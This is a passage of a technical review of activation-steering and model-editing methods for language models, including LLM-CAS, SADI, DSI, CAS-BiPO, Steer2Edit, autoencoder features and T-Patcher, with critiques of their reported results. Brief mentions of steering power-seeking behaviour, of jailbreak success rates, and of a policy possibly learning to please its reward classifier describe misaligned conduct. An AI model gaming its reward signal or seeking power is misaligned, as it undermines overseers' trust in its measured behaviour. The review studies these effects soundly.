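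An example with four neurons shows the effect. Zhang and colleagues don't specify the exact perturbation formulas, so the last two rows assume that scaling multiplies an activation by 1 + size · mask, with a size of 0.5, and that zeroing multiplies it by 1 − mask.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current activation | 2.00 | −1.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Learned template | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
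| Attribution, absolute and scaled | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Final mask | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| After scaling | 2.18 | −1.40 | 3.14 | 0.50 |
| After zeroing | 1.64 | −0.20 | 2.73 | 0.50 |

Only the second neuron changes much, because it has a large weight in the template and also matters for this input. The third neuron matters almost as much here, but its weight in the template is close to zero. With another input, the attributions would differ and the mask might give the most weight to the first neuron.

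LLM-CAS takes the absolute value, as SADI does when it builds its mask, and this discards the sign. A neuron that supported the wrong answer can therefore get the same weight as one that opposed it, and the policy then amplifies or silences both.

It is unclear how sparse the trained masks are. In the conference version, Zhang and colleagues captioned one table as showing the effect of perturbing different numbers of neurons, but the table contains only accuracy scores.

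### One question through the loop

Training starts by collecting questions the model gets wrong. In one of the paper's examples, from the story-ending task StoryCloze, Rick grows up in a troubled household, finds no support in his family and turns to gangs. The options are A, "He is happy now", and B, "He joined a gang", which is correct.

Suppose the model picks A. The question goes into the training set, and the agent receives the first state: the story's embedding, the wrong answer's score, the same score as the best so far, and a count of zero. The high-level network picks the language network, and the low-level network picks "scale" with a size of 0.5. The method computes attributions for this story, multiplies them by the template, and runs the model again with the perturbed activations.

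If the model still picks A, the agent receives at most the exploration bonus. The count goes up and the agent tries again, perhaps with "zero". If the model now picks B, the agent receives a positive reward and the best score improves. PPO later makes this action more likely in similar states, and a separate optimiser updates the template.

The state includes the best score but not the action that achieved it, so it doesn't show which perturbations the agent has already tried. The reward compares every attempt with the original answer, so repeating a successful perturbation earns the same reward again. Training therefore favours policies that find a good perturbation early and repeat it.

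### Results and the comparison with SADI

Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama 2 7B Chat, the 2023 model that Wang and colleagues had used for SADI. They compared LLM-CAS with ITI, CAA and a method they labelled "SADI", whose scores exactly match those of SADI's neuron version in the SADI paper. The scores for ITI, CAA and the unsteered model also match that paper, so Zhang and colleagues apparently copied the baselines instead of running them again. The table below adds SADI's head version, which they left out.

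| Test | No steering | CAA | SADI, neurons | SADI, heads | LLM-CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 65.06 | 74.65 | 67.57 | 79.75 | 76.04 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 88.63 | 91.16 | 88.69 | 92.20 | 91.30 |
| BoolQ | 70.52 | 74.98 | 70.40 | 74.35 | 74.47 |
| WinoGrande | 50.91 | 52.64 | 51.93 | 53.04 | 52.90 |
| **Average of these four** | 68.78 | 73.36 | 69.65 | 74.84 | 73.68 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 41.60 | 43.20 | 43.50 | 44.00 | 44.31 |
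| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 66.50 | 60.03 | 69.71 | 76.58 | 70.78 |
| TruthfulQA, best answer ranked first | 33.41 | 34.03 | 34.88 | 35.90 | 35.47 |
| ToxiGen, toxicity (lower is better) | 49.71 | 49.71 | 17.14 | 34.50 | 47.63 |

LLM-CAS improved the four-task average by 4.90 points, with 56% of the gain coming from StoryCloze. Its average was only 0.32 points higher than CAA's. If the test sets have the sizes Wang and colleagues report, each average has a standard error of about half a point, so this lead could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues write that their method consistently outperforms all the others on multiple-choice tasks, but CAA scored higher on BoolQ, and ITI scored 91.38 on SST-2.

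LLM-CAS beats the neuron version of SADI on most tests. Comparing with that version is partly reasonable because LLM-CAS also perturbs neurons, but it is not SADI's best version. The head version scores 1.16 points higher than LLM-CAS on the four-task average and is ahead on all six TruthfulQA measures. It also needs no trained policy, judge or first answer, although it requires a search for settings on each task.

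On TriviaQA, LLM-CAS scores 0.31 points higher than the head version, which would be a difference of about three questions on the 1,000-question test set that Wang and colleagues used. But a single run on 1,000 questions can only give a multiple of 0.1, so Zhang and colleagues must have averaged several runs or used a different number of questions to get a score of 44.31.

LLM-CAS trails SADI and ITI most clearly on toxicity. It lowered toxicity by about two points, to 47.63, while ITI lowered it to 45.27 and the SADI version in the same table lowered it to 17.14.

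With LLM-CAS, the share of true answers on TruthfulQA rose from 66.83% to 75.12%, but the share of informative answers fell from 99.51% to 94.22%. The conference version divides the questions into six categories. LLM-CAS scored lowest on the factual ones, where 63.3% of answers were both true and informative. The preprint describes the improvement in that category as modest, which is a weakness in a method intended to correct factual errors.

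### Scores below chance

Zhang and colleagues also tested LLM-CAS on two other models:

| Model | StoryCloze | SST-2 | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21.51 | 90.33 | 58.96 |
| Mistral 7B with LLM-CAS | 34.41 | 90.45 | 59.80 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 60.95 | 74.08 | 48.46 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B with LLM-CAS | 69.76 | 79.19 | 49.71 |

The largest gain, 12.9 points for Mistral on StoryCloze, is hard to interpret. Each story has two possible endings, so random guessing would score 50%, and Mistral scores far below that both with and without LLM-CAS. If the unsteered model always picks one of the two endings, choosing the one it rejected would score 78.49%.

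One possible cause is the answer format. If scoring uses the most likely next token overall, a model that begins its reply with "The" gets no credit, even if it would have gone on to choose the right ending. A perturbation could then raise the score by making the letters A and B more likely. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) found that such format errors can explain most of a steering gain. Its trained policy raised Gemma 2 2B's MMLU score from 51.5% to 55.55%, but restricting the unsteered model's output to the four valid letters gave 55.19%.

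Zhang and colleagues did not run this control. If they compared only the scores of A and B, format errors can't be the cause, and an error in the labels or the prompt becomes more likely. Either way, the result is poor evidence that LLM-CAS improves a model's understanding of stories.

### What random choices show

To test the parts of the method, Zhang and colleagues replaced the mask with a random selection of neurons, the policy's action with a random one, or both:

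| Variant | Four-task average | Change from no steering |
|---|---|---|
| Full LLM-CAS | 73.68 | +4.90 |
| Random mask | 68.84 | +0.06 |
| Random action | 65.70 | −3.08 |
| Random mask and action | 63.41 | −5.37 |

The mask and the trained policy both matter. With a random mask, the policy brings almost no benefit on average, and random actions make the model perform worse than it does with no perturbation.

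The researchers also conclude that the combined effect is greater than the sum of its parts, but in their results it is smaller. Replacing the mask lowers the score by 4.84 points and replacing the action lowers it by 7.98, which adds up to 12.82, but replacing both lowers it by only 10.27.

Even a random mask raised the StoryCloze score to 70.20, which was 47% of the full gain. SADI's random mask also produced 46% of SADI's gain on this task, although that experiment rescaled attention heads. Perhaps the unsteered model has a simple fault on this task, such as favoring one answer letter, that many different perturbations weaken.

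The random-action test doesn't show that the policy adapts to the input. Random actions include harmful ones, such as strong noise, so a policy that had learned to avoid those and applied the same mild scaling to every question would also beat random actions. The paper lacks a control that applies the best single action to every input with the same trained mask.

### What the method needs when deployed

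LLM-CAS needs the model's first answer before it can act, because its state includes quality scores for that answer. For a written answer, a deployed system would have to generate a response, have the judge score it, compute the attributions, and generate a second response with the perturbation. With n attempts, the model writes n + 1 answers. Integrated gradients adds several forward and backward passes through the model. Zhang and colleagues timed the policy, the mask and the model's own run, but their comparison doesn't list the judge's time.

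The judge receives only the input and the response, so it can do this without a reference answer. It may not do it well, because it is the same size and from the same family as the main model under test and probably lacks many of the facts that model gets wrong.

For multiple-choice questions, the quality score in training depends on whether the chosen option is correct. Zhang and colleagues do not explain what replaces it at test time, when the right answer should be unknown. This matters because the task is far easier if the policy has access to a signal of whether the first answer was right. On a two-option question, it then only has to flip a wrong answer. Such a policy could raise the StoryCloze score from 65.06 to 76.04 by leaving the right answers alone and flipping any 31% of the wrong ones, without using the content of the stories.

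The policy also trains only on questions that the model got wrong. In use, the model may answer most questions correctly, and a perturbation can make those answers wrong. A deployed system would need a gate that leaves good answers alone. The quality scores could provide one, but it would be only as reliable as the judge is at distinguishing good answers from bad. Zhang and colleagues write that their method does not harm general model behaviour, but their published experiments do not test unrelated abilities.

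### Choosing a perturbation or searching for one

The loop allows several attempts per input, with feedback after each, so a system can succeed either by choosing perturbations well or by trying many until one works.

Suppose that a random perturbation flips the model's answer to a two-option question 10% of the time, whether or not the answer was right. Applying one perturbation to every StoryCloze question would lower accuracy from 65% to about 62%. But if the system checked each answer against the correct one, kept the right answers, and tried up to four independent perturbations on each wrong one, it would fix 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of the wrong answers. Without any trained policy, accuracy would then reach about 77%, slightly higher than with LLM-CAS.

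The ablation suggests that Zhang and colleagues did not search in this way at test time. Their fully random variant scored 63.41 on StoryCloze, below the unsteered model's 65.06, but a system that used the correct labels to keep the best answer could never do worse than the unsteered model. This inference assumes that all variants went through the same test procedure. It also doesn't rule out that the state revealed whether the first answer was right, because the random variant chose its actions without using the state.

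Two further experiments would help settle the matter: running the trained policy for a single attempt with the quality scores removed from its state, and giving random perturbations the same number of attempts and the same judge as the trained policy.

These questions remain open. The paper appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, but the published version doesn't include the appendices it cites for the formal definitions of state and action, the data splits and the training settings. Zhang and colleagues promise to release their code, but as of December 2026 there seems to be no public repository or independent replication.

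### Policies that need no first answer

Cho and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO, but theirs doesn't need a first answer because it reads only the current token's hidden state at one layer. At each token, it picks one of about 16,000 sparse autoencoder features and adds that feature's direction to the hidden state. The model writes its answer once, with 8–9% more computation than usual.

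The gains beyond answer format are mixed. On BBQ, a test of social bias, accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 60.17% to 65.86%, while picking features at random lowered it to 58.36%. This is better evidence that the policy learned which features to pick than there is for LLM-CAS, since this policy had no access to quality scores. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the refusal score rose from 41.46% to 49.12%, but picking features at random also raised it to 45.35%. The same classifier provided both the training reward and the test score on HarmBench, so the policy may have partly learned what that classifier scores highly.

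Cho and colleagues also measured side effects, some of which were large. The policy trained on MMLU lowered the score on grade-school mathematics by more than 10 points. Their method requires a separate training run for each task and layer.

Feedback during use is easier to get in robotics, where the world changes in response to the system's actions. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy that sets the values of selected neurons in a robot-control model at every time step. The policy starts from a simpler controller that adjusts the neurons according to past errors, then improves through practice, with rewards for both the desired behaviour and completing the task. The method also needs a separate policy for every task.

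## Steering through a small set of neurons or features

Several methods newer than SADI and LLM-CAS try to change as few activations as possible. SADI and LLM-CAS also select which activations to change, but they don't try to minimise the number. Changing fewer activations might disturb less of the model's other behaviour, and a list of 64 neurons is easier to study than a vector with 4,096 entries.

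The numbers these methods report are hard to compare because each refers to a different activation. Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI), by Ernst and colleagues, selects entries of attention-head outputs. CAS-BiPO, from *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation* (Doan, Le and Nguyen, 2026), selects coordinates of the residual stream. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) selects heads and feed-forward neurons and edits their weights. Steering with a sparse autoencoder usually changes one entry of a learned dictionary.

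| Method | What it counts | Number changed | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSI | Entries of attention-head outputs, all layers | Often 64, of 69,632 to 147,456 | Dense |
| AUSteer | Entries of attention-head or feed-forward outputs, all layers | At most 100, of 131,072 in Llama 2 7B | Dense for heads, sparse for feed-forward outputs |
| CAS-BiPO | Residual-stream coordinates at one layer | About 1,100 to 1,800, of 4,096 | Only the selected coordinates |
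| Steer2Edit | Heads and feed-forward neurons | Depends on the behaviour | Dense |
| Autoencoder feature | Dictionary entries | 1, of about 131,000 in one Gemma autoencoder | Dense |

Even where the change to the residual stream starts out sparse, the following layers spread it to other coordinates.

### How DSI finds its neurons

DSI starts from positive and negative examples, as difference in means does. In the main experiments, a positive example is a question preceded by ten worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. A negative example is a question on its own. The aim is to make the model perform the task without the worked examples. The method has four steps:

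1. For each neuron i, compute a'_i, its average activation on positive examples minus its average on negative ones.
2. Estimate how much adding a'_i to the neuron would help. The estimate is g_i · a'_i, where g_i is the average gradient of the correct answer's logit (the score that a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities).
3. Give the n neurons with the largest estimates a scale s_i of 1 and all others a scale of 0. The intervention adds s_i · a'_i to each neuron.
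4. Recompute the gradients with this intervention in place, adjust all the scales, including those at zero, and keep only n nonzero ones. Repeat up to 50 times.

The fourth step minimises cross-entropy on the correct answers instead of maximising their logits, because raising every logit equally would not make the right answer more likely. Ernst and colleagues run the search ten times from different starting points. Raw gradients in deep networks are unstable, so they also modify the gradients, for example by treating the factor that normalises the hidden state as a constant.

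A finished DSI intervention adds the same numbers on every input. In Llama and Qwen models, it is therefore equivalent, like ITI, to adding one constant dense vector at each layer that contains a selected neuron. Restricting the number of neurons can't raise the best achievable score on the training examples above what dense vectors could reach, but it may make the intervention easier to interpret or less likely to overfit.

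### Twelve tasks and 64 neurons

Ernst and colleagues tested six "abstractive" tasks, where the answer does not appear in the question (translating a word into French), and six "extractive" ones, where it does (picking the fruit from three words). They used 100 examples of each kind to find the neurons and scored only the first token of the answer. For comparison, they tested function vectors, an earlier method that averages the outputs of influential attention heads into one dense vector for the residual stream. They reported average accuracy on questions without worked examples:

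| Model and task type | No intervention | Function vector, best layer | 64 neurons, ranked once | 64 neurons, refined | Thousands of neurons, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, abstractive | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 3 8B, abstractive | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B, abstractive | 0.01 | – | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, extractive | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
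| Qwen 3 8B, extractive | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B, extractive | 0.12 | – | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The 64 neurons make up less than 0.1% of the head-output neurons in each model, and between 4 and 32 were enough to activate many of the tasks. DSI often did as well as ten worked examples in the prompt. It was more reliable than function vectors, which scored zero on at least one abstractive task in both Llama and Qwen, even at the best layer for each task. With 64 neurons, DSI's lowest accuracy on any task was 0.70.

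These results show that 64 neurons can be enough, but not that sparse interventions are better than dense ones. DSI trains its scales on the correct answers to each task, whereas a function vector is an average of activations. The last column is also evidence against sparsity as the reason for DSI's lead, because using 2,560 to 4,096 neurons slightly improved every average. A fairer comparison would use a dense vector trained on the same examples with the same objective.

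Small sets of neurons work best when the neurons can come from several layers. Ernst and colleagues restricted DSI to one layer, a third of the way up the model, and found that this made little difference with 64 or more neurons. With fewer, the unrestricted version was considerably more accurate.

### Why neurons cannot be ranked one at a time

Measuring each neuron's effect separately and taking the top 64 would be simpler, but this fails when the effect of one change depends on another.

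Suppose that changing neuron A alone raises the correct answer's logit by 1.0, changing B alone raises it by 0.9, and changing C alone raises it by 0.6. If A and B both work by increasing the same attention head's weight on the same word, changing both may raise the logit by only 1.0, because that weight can't exceed 1. Changing the two top-ranked neurons would then raise the logit by 1.0, while changing A and C would raise it by 1.6 if their effects add. Re-estimating the effects after changing A would show that also changing B adds nothing.

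Neurons can also be useless alone and useful together. Transformers multiply activations in attention and in gated feed-forward layers. If a later step computes the product p·q, then changing p by δ_p and q by δ_q changes the product by

q·δ_p + p·δ_q + δ_p·δ_q

Ranking neurons by their separate effects leaves out the last term. If p and q are both 0, the first two terms vanish and both neurons rank last, even though raising each by 2 would raise the product by 4. Recomputing the gradients doesn't help while both stay at zero, but starting the search from random scales can help because the gradients are then no longer zero.

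Ernst and colleagues found both problems in practice. On the French translation task in Llama, they took the 16 neurons with the highest estimated effects and changed some of them one at a time. A few of these changes lowered the correct answer's logit. When they changed pairs of neurons in different layers, the best strength differed between the two neurons.

Refinement raised average accuracy over the six rows of the table from 0.67 to 0.92. Part of this gain may come from setting a separate strength for each neuron, since the version without refinement used one strength for all 64. Refining only the strengths of the original 64 neurons would show how much the choice of neurons matters. Without refinement, the modified gradients raised the average only from 0.64 to 0.67 and helped in just three of the six rows.

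### Small sets in longer text

Trained dense vectors had done well on AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts. It is a harder test for DSI because the model has to write whole responses. Ernst and colleagues applied DSI at every token except the first in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. DSI performed about as well as recent dense methods when it used as many neurons as the residual stream has entries (2,304 in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger). Reducing the set to 1,024 neurons lowered scores only slightly. Still smaller sets did worse, although Ernst and colleagues describe even 64 neurons as on par with dense baselines. Sparse interventions therefore had no clear advantage on AxBench.

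Some of the chosen neurons were also not specific to one concept. For the 9B model, Ernst and colleagues examined 150 concepts that DSI had steered successfully with 256 neurons each. They found 81 neurons that appeared in more than 80% of the sets, even though the concepts ranged from punctuation to emotional struggles. They suggest that these neurons support a process shared by many concepts. The neurons may instead reflect writing style, because GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive examples while the negative ones were ordinary model outputs.

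The other neurons in each set did depend on the concept. Grouping concepts by how many neurons they shared put court orders with other legal topics, and church references with religious affiliations. Some groups were looser, such as one that combined musical instruments, food, clothing and online casinos.

### Does steering more coordinates do harm?

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* makes a stronger case for small sets, arguing that a head's output mixes helpful, irrelevant and harmful coordinates, so steering all of them wastes effort or does damage. One experiment steered single coordinates of one head in layer 27 of Llama 2 7B Chat and measured accuracy on BoolQ. The unsteered model scored 70.52%, steering the whole head with SADI gave 73.70%, and steering only coordinate 84 gave 74.53%. Steering some other coordinates lowered accuracy, and adding two of these to a group of four helpful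 ones made the group less effective.

The effects of individual coordinates clearly differ, but the comparison with SADI is less certain. The experiment tried every fourth coordinate, 32 in all, and the best of 32 scores is probably partly due to luck. With 3,270 questions, a single score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is as large as the gap between coordinate 84 and SADI.

AUSteer, the paper's full method, avoids this kind of selection by choosing coordinates from contrastive pairs. Its better version beat SADI's average over five reasoning and mathematics tasks by 1.85 points on Llama 2, 1.91 on Gemma 2 9B and 2.41 on Qwen3 8B. That version steered feed-forward outputs in Llama and Gemma but attention heads in Qwen, so the best component to steer depends on the model.

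The most direct evidence that "steering less achieves more", as the paper's subtitle puts it, comes from enlarging the set. On COPA, the test of causes and effects, Llama 2 scored:

| Coordinates steered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Fewer than 100 | 82.8% |
| 200 | 77.2% |
| 500 | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | 70.8% |
| 5,000 | 70.4% |
| 10,000 | 70.4% |

This decline shows that AUSteer's rule works badly on many coordinates, but dense steering can still work, since CAA changes 4,096 coordinates and scored 75.2% on the same test. AUSteer's rule multiplies each selected activation by 1 + αr or 1 − αr, where the consistency r is usually at least 0.5. The main experiments tried values of α from 1 to 100. Even α = 1 usually raises or cuts an activation by at least half, which is a large disturbance when applied to thousands of activations. A search that included small enough values of α should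 have at least matched the unsteered score, apart from noise, because such values leave the model almost unchanged.

AUSteer selects the most consistent coordinates first, so adding more also brings in less consistent ones. A fair comparison would vary the number of coordinates while holding the overall size of the change constant.

### Learning a direction and a mask together

AUSteer and SADI choose coordinates first and set the change afterwards. CAS-BiPO learns both at once. It builds on BiPO, the preference training described earlier, and splits the steering vector into a direction v and a mask m:

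h' = h + α·(m ⊙ v)

During training, the mask's entries can take any value from 0 to 1, and gradient descent adjusts them together with v. Afterwards, entries above a threshold become 1 and the rest become 0. A penalty on the sum of the mask's entries is supposed to keep the mask small. Its weight is

λ = λ₀ · exp(5·(τ − ρ))

where τ is the desired share of zeros and ρ is the current share, so the penalty grows when too few entries are zero.

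Doan and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with a language model judging the responses on a scale from 1 to 4. At the highest steering strength, CAS-BiPO scored 2.86–2.87 for power-seeking, compared with 2.94 for dense BiPO. The scores were 3.73–3.77 and 3.84 for hallucination, and 3.96 and 3.98 for wealth-seeking. Doan and colleagues summarise this as 97–100% of the dense method's effectiveness with 10–30% of the dimensions.

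Both numbers make the method look better than it is. The 10–30% is the target share of coordinates to keep, but across behaviours the masks kept roughly 27–45%. In the power-seeking experiment, targets of 70%, 80% and 90% zeros produced masks with 66%, 68% and 68% zeros.

The training objective helps explain why the targets had so little influence. When the actual share of zeros is 68% and the target is 90%, the formula only triples the penalty. Doan and colleagues also multiply the penalty by +1 or −1, depending on whether a training step adds or subtracts the vector. That choice is random with equal odds, so the penalty pushes the mask's entries down in half of the steps and up in the other half, and the two effects cancel on average.

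The 97–100% is a ratio of raw scores, so it includes the score the model would have had without steering. For power-seeking, the dense vector scored 1.79 at strength −1 and 2.16 at strength 1. If the unsteered score lies between these, CAS-BiPO retained about 90–94% of the improvement, which is still a good result for a vector that changes fewer than half of the coordinates.

In the other direction, the sparse vectors sometimes worked better. At strength −2, they lowered the wealth-seeking score to 1.12–1.14, compared with 1.40 for the dense vector. Results were mixed on jailbreak defence, the fourth task. At strength 1, attacks succeeded 82% of the time with the dense vector and 49% with the sparse ones, but at strength 2 the rates were 0% and about 2%. The vectors may differ in length, in which case the same strength would change the model's activations by different amounts.

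### Where the 94.3% comes from

Doan and colleagues also report that a mask covering 26.7% of the coordinates captured 94.3% of the change caused by steering. They take this as evidence that a small set of coordinates transmits the behaviour.

However, the result follows largely from the mask itself. The vector was added at layer 15, and the change was measured at layer 16. Because the vector is zero outside the mask, all of the change at layer 15 lies inside the mask, whichever coordinates it contains. The residual stream carries the vector forward, and a single layer does little to spread the change to other coordinates. A random mask of the same size would probably have given a similar figure.

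Their control doesn't address this. They still steered with the trained mask, but measured how much of the change fell on a random 26.7% of the coordinates. They report 51.2% and call it proportional to size, though a proportional share would be 26.7%. The square root of 0.267 is 0.517, so their percentages are probably ratios of vector lengths rather than shares of a total. In that case, the trained mask held 0.943² = 89% of the squared length. The average changes they plot put about 58% of the total absolute change inside the mask, since the 1,092 masked coordinates changed by 0.0381 on average and all 4,096 by 0.0174.

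None of these measures shows that the chosen coordinates matter more for power-seeking than other coordinates do. The natural test is to fix a random mask of the same size, train a direction for it, and compare the judge's scores for the two masks. Doan and colleagues don't report such a test. A random mask might also score well, since training can adapt the direction to whichever coordinates the mask selects.

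The paper's causal theory has the same gap. It correctly treats the entire hidden state as the link between input and output, but it doesn't single out any coordinates, and the paper only assumes that a small subset of them provides that link.

### From a steering vector to edited components

Steer2Edit uses a steering vector v to decide which parts of the model to edit. Every attention head and every feed-forward neuron writes to the residual stream through a matrix W (for a neuron, a single value vector). The method changes this matrix by

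ΔW = λ · v̂ · kᵀ

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1 and k is Wᵀv scaled to length 1. The effect is easier to see in the component's output. Its part along v becomes 1 + λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖ times as large, and everything at right angles to v stays the same. The edit thus resembles SADI's rescaling of whole heads, but acts only on the part of the output that concerns the behaviour.

The number λ differs between components. Sun and colleagues first compute g, the cosine between v and the component's output for its average input. A positive g means that the component usually pushes toward the behaviour. Then

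λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − t, 0) / c

where t and c are settings that control how many components change and by how much. With t = 0.2 and c = 0.2, three components with g = 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 get λ = 2, −0.5 and 0. The method amplifies the first, weakens or reverses the second and leaves the third alone. Unlike SADI, it uses the sign of the average contribution. But a head that usually supports the behaviour can oppose it on a particular input, and the edit then amplifies the opposition.

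The edited model runs at its normal speed and needs no access to activations. The edits change only a few components but affect many dimensions of the residual stream, because each edit increases or decreases how much of the same dense vector v a component writes. Only the neurons' own activations gate the edits.

Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three activation-steering methods, including CAA, on safety, truthfulness and reasoning length. They measured side effects on mathematics, programming and other general benchmarks. At equal performance on those benchmarks, Steer2Edit beat the strongest alternative by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening reasoning. CAA came close to Steer2Edit on safety in Mistral 7B. The researchers may have weakened CAA by fixing its layer at a third of the model's depth instead of searching for the best one.

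The method's best settings for safety and truthfulness changed a small number of attention heads, but shortening the reasoning required edits to feed-forward neurons throughout the network. This suggests that not every behaviour depends on a small set of components, at least when they are identified this way.

### One dictionary entry, thousands of coordinates

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to make a small change. To steer with feature f, the user converts a hidden state into feature activations, sets the activation z_f to a chosen value c, converts the result back, and adds whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce. Because the conversion back is linear, everything else cancels and leaves

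h' = h + (c − z_f) · d_f

where d_f is the feature's direction. Only one dictionary entry has changed, but d_f is dense in the residual stream.

Setting the feature to c = 300 adds 300·d_f at a token where the feature is inactive and 260·d_f at a token where its activation is already 40. Since any given feature is inactive on most tokens, setting its value is almost the same as adding a fixed steering vector. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) therefore simplifies the procedure by adding a fixed multiple of the feature's direction.

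The main difference from an ordinary steering vector is therefore how one finds the direction. The autoencoder learns its dictionary without labels, and the user has to work out which feature produces the desired behaviour. To steer personality traits such as extraversion, Zhang, Wang and Su looked for features that were active far more often on descriptions of extraverted behaviour than on matched descriptions of introverted behaviour. They tested each candidate by steering with it, because a feature that responds strongly to a trait in the input doesn't always produce that trait in the output. They report better and more stable control than with CAA.

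### The dispute over autoencoder features

*AxBench* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, concludes that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this result underrates sparse autoencoders because it relied on feature descriptions written by language models. If a description is wrong, steering with the feature produces the wrong concept, even if the feature works well for another concept.

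Jørgensen and Hansen labelled the features with human data instead. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions by topic, such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they checked how well the share of tokens on which the feature was active predicted the tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little estimated influence on the output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They then steered Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32, tuning the strength separately for each pair.

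On several forums, the features scored about as well as the published result for LoRA, but below prompting. Some responses were fluent but absurd. For example, when the model with the "alcohol" feature was asked how to say "good evening" in French, it answered correctly and added a reminder to drink responsibly.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because the two results are for different concepts. The LoRA score covers the benchmark's prescribed concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the tags that best matched an existing feature. Their tags were also easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. Tuning the strength for each feature also helped, whereas the original experiments used one strength for all of them.

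Two of their results support the claim that poor labels were part of the problem. With the new labels, steering scored almost as high as prompting on whether the concept appeared in the response, which had not been true with the old labels. The features also steered well when the researchers skipped the filter for influence on the output, so a label based on what activates a feature can predict what the feature produces.

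The benchmark's judge adds some noise. When steered with a "spain" feature, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, but the judge gave it zero for concept presence. In a small trial with Danish students, Jørgensen and Hansen found signs that people rated some responses more generously than the judge did, but no clear bias between methods.

Their result applies to concepts for which the dictionary has a good feature, and a user who needs a particular behaviour may not find one. It also may not hold for other models, since the researchers couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the autoencoders available for it. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* compares steering methods on prescribed tasks, including one that combines several autoencoder features into one steering vector. On Gemma 2 9B, that method averaged 81.86 over the five reasoning and mathematics tasks, slightly more than CAA and slightly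 less than SADI. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it mainly useful in research, where it can test whether a feature's label is right.

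## T-Patcher: a new neuron for each mistake

T-Patcher adds a new neuron for each mistake and trains it to act only when that mistake is about to recur, whereas the methods described so far work with activations the model already has. Huang and colleagues designed it for models already in use, such as an online question-answering system that gives the same wrong answer to many users until someone corrects it. A lookup table of corrections is quick to set up, but it can fail when a user rephrases the question. Retraining the model with the mistakes added to its data works better but takes too much computation to repeat after every error.

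### A steering vector behind a gate

A patch extends the feed-forward layer's weighted sum of values by one term:

FFN_p(q) = FFN(q) + a_p·v_p, where a_p = Act(q·k_p + b_p)

Here k_p, b_p and v_p are the patch's key, bias and value. The other neurons' activations stay the same because Act works on each entry separately.

The patch therefore adds a fixed vector v_p, multiplied by a number that depends on the input, which makes it a steering vector with its own gate. The vector is also dense. Both models in the original experiments have a width of 768. Huang and colleagues start all 768 entries of v_p at random numbers between 0 and 5, and nothing in the training favours zeros. A patch is one neuron among thousands in the feed-forward layer, but it changes essentially every coordinate of the residual stream on the inputs that activate it, which should be very few.

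T-Patcher adds one patch to a classifier for each mistake. In generated text, every wrong token counts as a separate mistake. Huang and colleagues find the wrong tokens by teacher forcing: they give the model the correct answer up to some point and check whether it predicts the next token. If the model mispredicts the first and third tokens of a four-token answer, T-Patcher adds two patches, each trained on the query (the layer's input q) at its own position. It adds at most five patches per answer.

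### Three losses

Training changes only the patch's key, bias and value. The symbol q_e denotes the query at the mistake. The edit loss, which trains the patch what to add, is the task's ordinary loss. For generated text, this is −log p(correct token).

The activation loss makes the patch fire on the mistake:

l_a = exp(−(q_e·k_p + b_p))

Without it, a patch could stay inactive during training. If Act replaces negative numbers with zero and the patch's score is negative, the patch adds nothing to the output and gets no gradient from the edit loss.

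The memory loss keeps the patch silent elsewhere. Huang and colleagues store queries q_i from 40,000 other examples and penalise the patch's response to them in two ways:

l_m1 = average of exp(q_i·k_p + b_p − β)

l_m2 = average of exp(q_i·k_p − q_e·k_p − γ)

Both averages cover only the 1,000 stored queries with the largest terms. The first loss pushes their scores down, and the second pushes them below the score of the mistake. The full objective is

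l_e + l_a + 10·(l_m1 + l_m2)

β and γ act only as weights because they appear inside exponentials, where exp(x − β) = exp(−β)·exp(x), although Huang and colleagues present β as a threshold and γ as a margin. With their settings for BERT and BART, β = −3 and γ = 3, the first term gets a weight of about 20 and the second a weight of about 0.05. The second term still matters a little, since leaving it out lowered the success rate from 1.00 to 0.95.

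The stored queries stay valid as patches are added, because all weights below the last feed-forward layer are fixed and a given text always produces the same query there. A new patch can't change the gate of an old one. It can undo an earlier correction only by firing on the same query, and the memory can include queries from earlier edits to prevent this.

### A worked gate

Huang and colleagues start each key at q_e/‖q_e‖², so that the mistake scores exactly 1 before any bias. For a mistake at (2, 1), the squared length is 5 and the key is (0.4, 0.2). Compare three queries, using the same simple version of Act:

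| Query | Score q·k_p | Score with bias −0.7 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mistake, (2, 1) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A paraphrase, (1.8, 1.2) | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
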